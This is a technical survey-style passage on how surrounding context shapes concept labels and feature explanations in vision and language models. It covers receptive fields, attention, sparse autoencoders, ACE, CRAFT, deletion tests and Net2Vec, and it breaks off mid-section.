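# Context dependence of concept meaning in explanations of vision and language models

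## Concepts, features and how surroundings enter an activation

Concept-based explanation methods use familiar words, such as "fur" or "coffee", to describe what a neural network has learned. The network processes an image or a text layer by layer. At each layer it computes an activation, a vector of numbers, for every position, meaning each cell of a grid over the image or each token (a word or part of one) in the text. These numbers result from training, and few of them mean anything to a reader. An analyst searches them for a pattern and names it, then uses the name as evidence about the network, such as whether a "wolf" score came from the animal or from the snow behind it.

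An analyst usually names a feature once, but the network computes each activation from more than the patch or token under study. The context of a patch or token is everything else in the input. The same patch of fur, or the same word, can produce different activations in different contexts, so a name that fits in one context may mislead in another.

### Features, concepts and the data behind a label

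A concept is a property that a person can name. A feature is a unit in the network, or a direction in its activation space, whose strength one can measure on a given input. Explaining a feature means claiming that it stands for a certain concept, and the claim can be wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), a replication of published results on the open model Llama 3.1, uses a fairly demanding standard for such claims. The feature has to activate reliably when the concept is present in the input, and changing the feature has to change the corresponding concept in the output.

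Analysts find such pairings by starting with either the concept or the network. Those who start with the concept collect examples with and without it, then fit a concept vector, which is a direction in activation space that separates the two groups. Those who start with the network extract many features, then name each one by examining the inputs on which it is strongest. Both procedures depend on a discovery set, the images or texts used to find, fit or label the concept. If every furry animal in that set stands in snow, the analyst has no basis in the data for preferring "fur" to "fur in snow".

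Features in large language models are mostly named automatically. The largest set that the AI company Anthropic extracted from its model Claude 3 Sonnet contains about 34 million features, far too many to examine by hand. In the usual procedure, as Ronge and colleagues describe it, a second language model receives samples of text on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other samples, and the description's score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity. This procedure uses only the feature's activity and doesn't test its effect on the output. Ronge and colleagues ask whether such descriptions might hide how much the activity depends on context.

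### How surroundings reach a position

A convolutional network computes each activation from a small window of activations in the layer below. Those came from windows of their own, so the region of the image that can affect one position widens with every layer. This region is the position's receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network with a single path from input to output:

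$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $k_l$ is the width of the window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its window moves between outputs. Two layers with windows three wide and strides of one give a field 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels wide. If the first layer has a stride of two, the second layer's term doubles to 4 and the field is 7 pixels wide.

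Receptive fields in real networks are much larger. According to a table by Araujo and colleagues, a position in the final feature map of the image classifier VGG-16 has a receptive field 212 pixels wide. The width is 483 pixels for the later ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. Such networks commonly take images 224 pixels wide, so a central position in either ResNet can draw on the entire image. Neighbouring positions in all three networks are 32 pixels apart, so two horizontal neighbours in VGG-16 share 180 of the 212 pixels in each row of their fields. An activation that an analyst calls "the patch with the ear" therefore has most of the photograph as its input.

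The pixels in the receptive field do not all affect the output equally. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measures a pixel's influence by a partial derivative, which is the rate at which the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. In a one-dimensional stack of layers with windows two wide, strides of one, all weights equal to one and no nonlinear steps, a pixel's influence is the number of paths from it to the output, which is a binomial coefficient. With ten layers, the field has eleven pixels. The middle pixel has 252 paths to the output, and each end pixel has one.

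As such a stack grows deeper the profile approaches a Gaussian bell curve. For $n$ layers with uniform windows of width $k$ its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

so 24 layers with windows three wide give a standard deviation of 4 pixels inside a field of 49. Well over nine-tenths of the influence comes from the middle 17 pixels. The theoretical field widens in proportion to the number of layers and the bell curve only in proportion to its square root. In simulations Luo and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.56 where the derivation predicts 0.5. The derivation leans on linear layers with similar weights, and trained networks depart from it (the effective field of some of them starts small and grows during training). Still, it gives a reasonable default expectation for convolutional networks: the surroundings enter every activation, and the near surroundings enter much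 more strongly than the far ones.

Transformers, the architecture of current language models and of many vision models, have no such fall-off built in. Their route for context is attention. From the activation $x_s$ at each position $s$ the network computes a query $\mathbf{q}_s$, a key $\mathbf{k}_s$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_s$, each of them a vector. It then updates the activation at position $t$ by a weighted sum of values:

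$$x_t' = x_t + W_O\sum_s a_{ts}\,\mathbf{v}_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_t\cdot\mathbf{k}_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_r \exp(\mathbf{q}_t\cdot\mathbf{k}_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

The number $d$ is the length of the queries and keys, and $W_O$ is a matrix of learned weights that maps the sum back to the size of $x_t$. The weights $a_{ts}$ are positive and add up to one. A distant position whose key matches the query can therefore contribute more than an adjacent one. (A layer runs several of these computations in parallel and has other steps besides, which the formula leaves out.)

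In a vision transformer, the positions are square patches of the image, and in the standard design every patch can draw on every other from the first layer onwards. Most language models restrict the sum to positions up to and including $t$, so two texts that agree up to and including a word yield the same activation at that word, whatever follows. This is easy to forget when reading a feature's top examples. For instance, the activation at "bank" can carry information about the river in "the river bank" but not in "the bank of the river", where "river" comes later.

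In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how far a token's activation overlaps with those before it. They took activations from two pretrained language models on samples of the Pile, a large public text collection, and projected each token's activation onto the space spanned by the preceding activations. A context of 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. They also estimated how many independent quantities are needed to describe the activations at a given position across many texts. That number rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant for an artificial signal with no dependence on position. Both results are consistent with activations accumulating context. However, the 80% cannot be read as the share that attention carried in, because similar tokens in the same text would overlap to some degree anyway.

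### A patch of white fur

Suppose that the activation at some image position has three components. A patch of white fur alone gives (2, 0, 0), snow around the patch adds (0, 1, 0), and a sofa around it adds (0, 0, 1). The network computes a "polar bear" score by multiplying the components by the output weights (0.5, 2, −1) and adding up the products.

The patch contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 on its own, 1 + 2 = 3 in snow, and 1 − 1 = 0 on the sofa. Neither the isolated score of 1 nor the two-scene average of 1.5 matches its contribution in either scene.

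The isolated score of 1 correctly measures what the fur does by itself in this example, because the example is additive. The context adds its own components and leaves the fur component at 2, so the fur contributes 1 in all three cases and the snow or the sofa contributes the rest. A real network is not guaranteed to be additive, since a nonlinear step after the mixing can enlarge or erase the fur component depending on what else is present. Even in the additive case, the analyst must already know which component is which. Someone who has only the activation (2, 1, 0) and the label "white fur" will attribute all 3 points to fur, and someone who works with cut-out segments will measure (2, 0, 0) and apply the result to whole scenes.

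For some concepts, an isolated patch has no correct score. *ConceptSeg-R1* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for outlining concepts in images, separates concepts that depend mainly on intrinsic appearance from those that exist only in relation to their surroundings, such as camouflage, saliency and shadows. Cognitive scientists drew a related distinction decades earlier. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) cites Barsalou (1982) for the way a concept's meaning shifts with context, and gives the zebra and the zebra crossing as an example.

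### Sparse autoencoders

In the fur example each component had one meaning. Real activations do not come sorted like this, because a network can represent more properties than its activations have dimensions, and single components then respond to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a common tool for sorting them. It is a small network that analysts train to rebuild each activation from a few active features out of a large dictionary. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the encoder and decoder are

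$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The activation $x$ has $n$ numbers, and $f(x)$ lists the strengths of $m$ features, where $m$ is typically much larger than $n$. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, and the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ have $m$ and $n$ entries. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear and is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The output $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise a loss, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives as

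$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

The squared distance $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$ penalises poor reconstruction. The term $\lVert f(x)\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute feature strengths, and it pushes most of them to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) multiplies each strength in the penalty by the length of that feature's column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, so that training cannot lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns. Other variants drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

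Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_j$ from here on, is the direction that feature $j$ adds to the reconstruction. This direction and the rule the encoder uses to compute the feature's strength are the same for every input. The formulas also contain no terms for neighbouring positions. *Latent Terms* (2026) notes that SAEs on language models are trained on individual token-level activations. The surroundings can affect a feature only through the changes they have already made to $x$.

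### Three claims about context

The statement that features depend on context can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

Context dependence can mean that the same patch or token activates different features in different contexts. One can test this by keeping the patch or token fixed, changing its surroundings and listing the active features each time. White fur changes from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 0, 1) when a sofa replaces the snow. In text, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE feature in a model of Google's Gemma 2 family that is active on every token after a punctuation mark. The word "the" activates this feature when it follows punctuation but not elsewhere, so a list of the words that activate it would tell a reader very little. This dependence is not a defect in the network, and it misleads readers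 only when the feature's label names the token and omits its position after punctuation.

Some features track single words. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, analysed 3.9 million features from six models and studied those that fire on only one vocabulary item. These features concentrate in early layers, as one would expect if each round of attention mixes in more of the surroundings. Deleting such a feature lowered the model's logit for the token (its raw score, before conversion to a probability) in 178 of 208 layer conditions, so the features are not just artefacts of the dictionary. But a feature that fires on no other word may still fire on only some occurrences of its own word, so the finding limits the claim about tokens and contexts without refuting it.

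A separate claim is that the same, unchanged feature responds to different things in different datasets. Suppose a feature fires on every occurrence of the word "bank", regardless of context. On a discovery set of business news, the label "financial institution" fits every case. On a set of canoeing guides, the encoder computes the same function, but the label is wrong because "bank" now means the edge of a river. So even a feature that ignores context can have a label that holds for only one dataset.

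The feature may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, only one of which appeared in the discovery set. For example, the coffee feature in the title of Ronge and colleagues' paper activates on coffins, which a set of café reviews would not reveal. The data can also change within one text, so much that a direction separating true from false statements reverses during a conversation. In all these cases, the remedy is to run the feature on inputs from outside the discovery set, and a high score on held-out samples from the same source is not enough.

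The remaining claim is that one feature or direction has different effects on the output in different contexts. Testing this requires an intervention, because descriptions of when a feature is active cannot settle it. Analysts often use steering, which means adding to or changing a feature inside the running model and observing the output. In an Anthropic demonstration that Ronge and colleagues recount, someone asks Claude 3 Sonnet for the best way to reach the grocery store down the street, and the model's answer begins with walking. When a feature for "transit infrastructure" is set to five times its maximum value, the answer becomes to walk across the bridge. Ronge and colleagues reproduced basic steering on Llama 3.1 but found it fragile, with results that depended on the layer, the size of the change and the context.

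In the fur example, the score is a weighted sum, so removing the fur component lowers it by 1 in every scene. A single nonlinear step, such as a ReLU that turns negative scores into zero, can make this effect depend on the scene. In snow, removing the fur still lowers the score from 3 to 2. On the sofa, removing the same component lowers the sum from 0 to −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the score does not change.

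Hoang and colleagues carried out the corresponding measurement on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, with SAEs of about 65,000 features at the twelfth layer. For each context $c$ in which feature $j$ is active, they removed the feature from the reconstruction and recorded the change in the logits:

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi\big(\hat{x}^{(c)} - f_j(x^{(c)})\,d_j\big) - \phi\big(\hat{x}^{(c)}\big)$$

Here $\hat{x}^{(c)}$ is the reconstructed activation in context $c$, $f_j(x^{(c)})$ is the strength of feature $j$ there, and $\phi$ is the rest of the model, from that layer to the logits. The baseline is the reconstruction because using the original activation would count the SAE's errors as effects of the feature. If $\phi$ were linear, every $\Delta_j^{(c)}$ would lie along one line through the origin, and only its length would vary. Any spread in direction must come from nonlinear steps in the later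 layers, which respond to the rest of the input.

In all three types of SAE compared, most features changed the logits along more than one direction. How widely the effects spread depended on the task the features came from. In one task, the model uses facts from training to complete sentences about which country a city is in. Features for this task often had effects confined to a few dimensions, though usually more than one. In another task, the prompt contains a string of random words followed by a target word, then later repeats the string, so the correct continuation is the target. Features for this kind of copying, and for following rules given in the prompt, had mostly diffuse effects.

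This is expected for the copying features, because a feature that helps the model copy whatever word followed a string must affect the logits differently for different words. Its function is stable, but a label that names an output would be wrong in nearly every prompt. The several directions of the country features are a bigger problem for steering with a single vector, because the information in that task is supposed to stay the same across prompts. The comparison between the two groups is weakened by their selection and size. Hoang and colleagues selected them by different procedures, with between 2,828 and 12,900 features per SAE for the country task and 4 to 78 for each of the copying and rule-following tasks. The measurements also come from one layer of one fairly small model.

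## Finding image concepts from cut-out pieces and from pieces left in place

Text reaches a language model already split into tokens, but a photograph does not come divided into pieces that a person could name. An analyst who starts without a list of visual concepts has to choose the pieces and decide whether the network processes each one alone or inside its image. The second choice affects what the piece appears to mean.

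### ACE: segments on a grey background

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) found concepts by cutting pieces out of images. Their method, ACE, needs only a trained classifier and some images of one class, and it returns a ranked list of concepts for that class. They applied it to Inception-V3, a convolutional network, on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used 50 images per class to discover the concepts.

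ACE divides every image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, object parts and textures. That makes 145 segments per image and 7,250 per class. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, ignoring its proportions, and fills the area around it with a grey of value 117.5, which Inception-V3 treats as zero. The network then processes the padded segment as if it were a photograph, and ACE records the activation at a late layer. (Earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures, later ones at matching objects, and Ghorbani and colleagues picked the layer with the best compromise.)

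K-means, an algorithm that groups vectors around a fixed number of centres, sorts these activations into 25 clusters. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and drops clusters that have few members or come from few images. The remaining clusters are candidate concepts. In pictures of police vans, for example, this step removes grass that appears in only one picture but keeps asphalt, which appears in nearly all of them.

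ACE ranks the candidates by their TCAV scores. For each candidate, it finds a concept vector that points towards the cluster's activations. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which a small step along this vector raises the class score. ACE computes the vector from padded segments but takes the step from the activations of whole images, so the ranking assumes that a piece has roughly the same direction in activation space whether it is cut out or left in place.

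People found the clusters coherent. Thirty participants picked the odd one out among six images, and they were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts labelled by humans. When they described a cluster in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. These results show how the segments look to people, and they would be the same even if the network treated each segment differently in its original photograph.

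In another experiment, closer to that question, Ghorbani and colleagues placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image, 100 times per class. The network recognised the class in more than 80% of these images for 20 classes, including zebra, and in more than 40% for over half of the classes. Guessing among a thousand classes would succeed 0.1% of the time. This supports working with cut-out pieces, at least for classes that this network recognises by local texture. For the other classes, the result doesn't show whether the arrangement, the background or something else was missing.

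ACE can also find parts of an object's surroundings if they form their own segment. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected contained a jersey. But ACE cannot detect an effect of the jersey on the activation at the ball, because the network never processes the two together.

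### CRAFT: crops instead of segments

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) replaced the segments with rectangular crops, each enlarged to the network's input size. These crops need no padding, and current networks often train on crops, so the input is less unusual than a segment on grey. The crops come from images that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, so that the network's mistakes can show up in the concepts.

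For a convolutional network, CRAFT averages the activations over all positions of a crop, which leaves one vector per crop. With $n$ crops and vectors of length $p$, these form a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller matrices whose product approximates $A$:

$$\min_{U\ge 0,\; W\ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A-UW^{\mathsf T}\rVert_F^2$$

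The $r$ columns of $W$ are concept vectors, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in a crop. The squared norm is the sum of the squared errors over all entries. A crop that shows half fur and half grass can contain some of both concepts, whereas K-means has to put it in one cluster. For a new image, CRAFT keeps $W$ fixed and solves for the amount of each concept. If a concept seems unclear, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations from an earlier layer.

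CRAFT measures importance by disturbing the amounts. It multiplies each of them by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and runs the rest of the network to obtain an output $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index:

$$S_i^T=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the random numbers except $M_i$. The numerator is how much $Y$ varies when only $M_i$ changes, averaged over all values of $M_{\sim i}$.

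The total index includes effects that a concept has only when another is present. Suppose that a "chain saw" score requires both an engine and a blade, so that $Y=M_1M_2$. The variance of $Y$ is 7/144 and the index's numerator is 4/144 for either concept, so each has an index of 4/7. If one averages over the blade first and then varies the engine, the engine accounts for only 3/7 of the variance. The remaining 1/7 comes from the interaction between the two concepts and is counted in both of their total indices. An analyst who reads only the index can see that the engine matters but can't tell that it matters only with a blade.

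Fel and colleagues mainly object that the fill value around ACE's pieces can bias the explanation. This is plausible because the network may respond to the grey area or to the edge where it meets the segment, and K-means would then group segments partly by how much padding they have. Their direct evidence is a side-by-side display for three classes, in which CRAFT's concepts for "church", for example, look like a vault, a cross and stained glass. The display does not vary only the fill, so it cannot show how large the bias is.

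They also tested the complete methods on people. Participants studied images with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its output on new images. A score of 1 means that they were as accurate as people who had seen no explanation. On a husky and wolf classifier with a bias for participants to find, ACE scored 1.15, while CRAFT scored 1.38 with the concepts alone and 1.53 with maps of where each concept lay in the image. The difference was smaller on a task with fossil leaves (1.05 for ACE and 1.15 for CRAFT). On two species of fox, both scored below 1 (0.78 for ACE and 0.87 for CRAFT). CRAFT clearly did better than ACE in these tests, but it differs from ACE in its pieces, factorisation and importance score, and any of these could be the reason.

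CRAFT's concept labels still come from cropped pieces of images. A ResNet-50 classifies a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, and the two most influential concepts are "dirt" and "ski pants". People in pictures of shovels often wear ski pants to clear snow, and the "ski pants" concept is named after crops from such pictures. The name describes the images used to find the concept rather than the astronaut's clothing, which is a spacesuit.

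More recent work finds concepts without cutting up images. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) train SAEs on activations from whole images. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) need no example images of a concept. They write captions that mention the concept and average the captions' vectors from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. They then use a linear map to bring another vision model's activations into that space. ACE and CRAFT are now mainly of historical interest, but the question about isolated pieces applies to any test that shows a network part of an image.

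### What isolation changes

The most obvious change is in scale. If an image is divided into 15 square segments of equal size, enlarging one to fill the input makes it about 3.9 times as wide and as tall. With 80 segments, the factor is about 8.9. A texture therefore reaches the network several times larger than it was in the photograph. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure works best for classifiers that tolerate changes of scale and proportion. The enlargement also has an advantage, since ACE put two car windows in the same cluster although one was twice the size of the other.

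Isolation also removes whatever the surroundings had added to the activation, such as the snow component around the patch of white fur. A less obvious change is that it can switch features on. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study neurons that become more active when a concept is absent. They write $[x, C=1]$ for an input $x$ that contains the concept and $[x, C=0]$ for the same input without it. Neuron $j$ encodes the absence of the concept if

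$$f_j([x, C=1]) < f_j([x, C=0])$$

where $f_j$ is the neuron's activation. The definition holds only relative to the input $x$, because the same concept may lower the neuron in one image and have no effect in another. A concept here is a family of input patterns that share an effect on the neuron, for instance pictures of dog snouts.

A network can build such a neuron using only a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and another input that raises the neuron's activation. Suppose that a neuron computes $2a-3b$ and replaces negative results with zero, where $a$ is the strength of "setter's snout" and $b$ that of "spaniel's snout". In a photograph of both dogs, with $a=b=1$, the neuron's activation is 0. If an analyst cuts out the setter's head and shows it to the network alone, the activation is 2. Clustering would then treat this activation as typical of the setter's head,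 although the neuron was inactive in the photograph. The spaniel's head alone gives 0, as a blank image would, so this method does not reveal that the spaniel inhibits the neuron. Non-negative factorisation cannot express this inhibition either, because its concepts can only add to an activation.

Hesse and colleagues trained a small network that learned this arrangement. The network had to distinguish images of scattered pixels that included green from those that did not. The "no green" output gave positive weight to red and blue pixels and negative weight to green ones. In such a network, a red pixel cut out of an image containing green would count as evidence that the image has no green.

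For large classifiers, they used insertion. For each channel in the final layer before the classification step, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48 by 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each. The patch covers less than 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. The patches were random, the ones that activated the channel most, or the ones that activated it least. The table gives the mean activations.

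| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, a random patch lowered the activation by about a tenth. The least activating patch lowered it by about two thirds in VGG19 and five sixths in ResNet-50. In the vision transformer, ViT-B/16, the random patch lowered it by 0.04 and the least activating one by 0.10, so a larger share of the drop may come from pasting in any patch at all. Hesse and colleagues also tried patches of concepts that an older method lists as a neuron's logical "not" because they rarely overlap with the neuron's activity in a dataset. These had no more effect than random patches, so a concept that rarely appears where a neuron is active does not necessarily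 suppress it.

The experiment shows that a small patch far from the centre can strongly suppress a channel. It doesn't show how often ordinary surroundings do so, because the inserted patches are the most extreme available. It also gives only one activation per channel and image, so it can't distinguish a drop at the original object from low values at the corner. The result implies that cutting a piece out of its image can raise a feature's activation by removing the surroundings that suppressed it. Finding out how many of ACE's or CRAFT's concepts include such activity would require comparing each piece alone with the same piece in its image.

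### Pieces left in place

The alternative is to run the network on whole images and take the pieces from its activation maps. The final map of a ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 positions for an image 224 pixels wide, so 50 images yield 2,450 vectors from 50 runs of the network, compared with 7,250 runs for ACE. One can cluster or factorise these vectors, then mark the positions in each image that belong to a concept. This avoids grey fill and rescaling, and features suppressed in the whole image stay suppressed. But each vector can draw on the whole image, so similar vectors may come from positions with similar surroundings rather than similar content.

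A small calculation shows when this happens. Suppose that the activation at a position has a part of length 1 for what is there, cow hide or sheep's wool, and a part of length $c$ for the surroundings, a meadow or a barn, and that all four parts are at right angles to one another. The squared distance is $2c^2$ between a cow in a meadow and a cow in a barn, and 2 between a cow in a meadow and a sheep in a meadow. If K-means forms two clusters from one example of each combination, it groups them by animal when $c$ is less than 1 and by surroundings when $c$ is greater than 1. When it groups them by surroundings, the analyst finds a concept that covers both hide and wool and has to call it something like "meadow", although no position in it shows grass.

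Cutting the pieces out sets $c$ to zero, which guarantees a grouping by animal in this example. However, the grey fill also surrounds each piece, and if its contribution varies enough from piece to piece, it can determine the grouping in the same way.

Factorisation and SAEs have an advantage over K-means because they can give the animal and the surroundings separate features. To do so, they need data that shows the same animal in different surroundings. If every cow stands in a meadow and every sheep in a barn, a single feature for "cow in meadow" reconstructs the activation perfectly with a strength of $\sqrt{1+c^2}$. Separate features for cow and meadow need strengths that add up to $1+c$, which is always more. A penalty on the sum of strengths therefore favours the merged feature.

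Fel and colleagues report that an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues, which factorised the activation maps of whole images, treated grass at the bottom of an image and grass at the top as different concepts. They consider this a drawback and attribute it to working at the level of convolutional kernels. Context may also contribute, since grass at the top of a photograph usually has different surroundings from grass at the bottom. The split is an error if the goal is to find where the network detects grass, but it may be accurate if later layers treat the two differently.

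Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023), in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, combine isolated patches with information about position. They object that ACE misses any concept absent from its chosen images, and they group the network's channels instead of pieces of images. Their method divides each image into square patches and runs the network on each patch alone. For each channel of the last convolutional layer, it records the position of the patch with the strongest response. After $N$ images, each channel has a list of $2N$ coordinates, and channels with similar lists form a concept. An ear channel and a fur channel could be grouped together because ears and fur are usually in the same place, even though the network processed each patch without its neighbours.

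In vision transformers, the natural pieces are the patch tokens, the activations at the individual square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with patches 16 pixels wide, has 196 patch tokens. An SAE trained on patch tokens uses the formulas given earlier, with one token as $x$, and the strengths of each feature form a map of 14 by 14 cells. The map shows where the information about a concept is, which may differ from where the concept appears in the image. For example, attention may have moved information about the sea onto the patches that show a whale.

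Olson and colleagues instead used the class token, an additional token that summarises the image. They cite Stevens and colleagues as having trained SAEs on patches. Readers can't mistake a class-token feature for the content of one patch. At layer 36 of the vision transformer DINOv2, Olson and colleagues found 90 features that were each active on several ImageNet classes that together made up exactly one broader category, such as whales or warships. They had to compute a separate relevance map to see which part of an image such a feature depends on. Without this map, it would be hard to tell whether a feature represents "whale" or "open sea with something in it".

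How much a patch carries from elsewhere is measurable. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare two runs of a classifier, one on an image and one on a copy from which they have removed a cue. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, the cue is the background and the bird stays the same. Any difference between the runs at the bird's positions must come from its surroundings. They write $h_l^+(u)$ and $h_l^-(u)$ for the activations at position $u$ in layer $l$ with and without the cue, and define the locality of the cue as

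$$L_l=\frac{\sum_{u\in Q}\lVert h_l^+(u)-h_l^-(u)\rVert_2}{\sum_{u}\lVert h_l^+(u)-h_l^-(u)\rVert_2}$$

where $Q$ is the set of positions that the cue covers. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) At the input all of the difference lies in $Q$ and the locality is 1. Wang and Lu report that locality falls with depth across datasets and architectures.

As locality falls, a growing share of the trace left by the water lies outside the water. Part of that share may be in the class token, which always counts as outside. Locality also depends on the size of the cue. If the background covers 80% of the positions and its trace is spread evenly, its locality is still 0.8. The fall is therefore more informative than any single value. It supports reading late patch activations as representing the patch in the context of its image, and it makes early layers the safer place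 to look for concepts that belong to the patch alone.

### What deletion tests can miss

To check whether a network uses a concept, an analyst can delete it and see whether the output changes. If the concept has spread beyond its original positions, deleting it there is not enough. Wang and Lu tested this by replacing the activations at the cue's positions in layer $l$ with those from the image without the cue, then running the remaining layers. They compare the effect with that of removing the cue from the image itself:

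$$W_l=\frac{s-s_l}{s-s_{\text{removed}}}$$

Here $s$ is the class score for the original image, $s_l$ the score after the replacement and $s_{\text{removed}}$ the score for the image without the cue. If the scores are 8, 7.4 and 5, then $W_l$ is 0.6/3 = 0.2, so the replacement undoes a fifth of the cue's effect.

In Wang and Lu's results, locality starts to fall while $W_l$ is still high, and in later layers $W_l$ drops too and remains low. Deleting "water" from the water positions of a late layer would change little because those positions no longer control the effect. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the network ignores water. Wang and Lu kept only cues whose removal clearly lowered the class score, so weaker cues may behave differently.

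Deleting the pixels avoids this problem because the cue never enters the network. However, Canizales and colleagues conclude that the classifiers they studied base many decisions partly on correlated context, such as water in images of ships. If a network also uses such context to infer the object itself, an image of a harbour with the boats painted out could still produce some "boat" in the activation. An unchanged output could then mean either that the network does not use the concept or that it inferred the concept from the surroundings. To tell these apart, the analyst has to measure both the output and the strength of the concept in the activation after the deletion.

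Deleting part of an image can also add evidence for a class. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier of skin lesions on data in which every benign image contained a colourful patch and no malignant image did. A standard correction discourages the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign". After this correction, the classifier still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when they had a patch next to them, because it used the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant". Discouraging this as well raised the figure to 43%. For such a classifier, removing the patch from a benign image both takes away evidence for "benign" and adds evidence for "malignant".

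Canizales and colleagues delete concepts from the activation of the whole image, which the surroundings have already influenced. One of their procedures sets the activation's inner product with the deleted concept's vector to zero and keeps its inner product with every other concept on a list unchanged. Simply removing the component along the deleted concept's vector can give a very different result when concepts overlap. For example, if "harbour" is (1, 0), "ship" is (0.6, 0.8) and the image is (2, 1), both concepts have an inner product of 2 with the image. Removing the harbour component leaves (0, 1), which lowers the inner product with "ship" to 0.8. Their procedure gives (0, 2.5), which keeps it at 2. A drop in the ship score after simple removal could therefore come from losing part of "ship" rather than from an effect of "harbour".

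They then search for minimal sets of concepts. In some correctly classified pictures of ships, keeping "harbour" and deleting every other concept on the list preserves the prediction, and in some pictures of deer, keeping only "forest" does. In other cases the prediction changes only when two concepts, such as "bay" and "countryside", are deleted together. A test that deletes one concept at a time would find no effect for either. An image can have many such sets. For correctly classified cars, the average was about 1,600 per image in one combination of model and search procedure, although ten or fewer sets usually cover all the images in a group.

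Some of the sets look wrong. With CLIP itself as the classifier, one of the most widely shared sets for ships contains "sausage" alongside "boat", "wreck" and "sea". The search for sufficient sets also assumes that restoring a deleted concept never turns the prediction away from the original class. Canizales and colleagues checked this by adding up to ten random concepts to sets that had passed the test. The prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of trials, depending on the model and the class. So "forest" may be enough for "deer" when every other concept on the list is deleted, but not when another concept is restored.

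## Concept vectors that depend on the background in their training images

ACE and CRAFT search for unlabelled concepts. An analyst who already has a concept in mind, such as "sheep", can instead outline the sheep in some photographs and fit a vector that separates positions inside the outlines from those outside. The photographs stay whole, but the negative examples then come from the area around the sheep, which is usually a meadow.

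### How Net2Vec fits a vector

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) introduced this approach in *Net2Vec*. An earlier method, NetDissect, matched each concept with a single filter, which is one component of the activation. Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts need several filters and that one filter often helps to encode several concepts, so they gave every filter a weight and used the list of weights as the concept vector. They also tried a version with only a few non-zero weights. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) use both versions as baselines in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, with 16 non-zero weights in the second.

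The vector works as a small classifier that runs at every position $u$ of the activation map:

$$M(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(u)}},\qquad s(u)=\sum_k w_k\,A_k(u)$$

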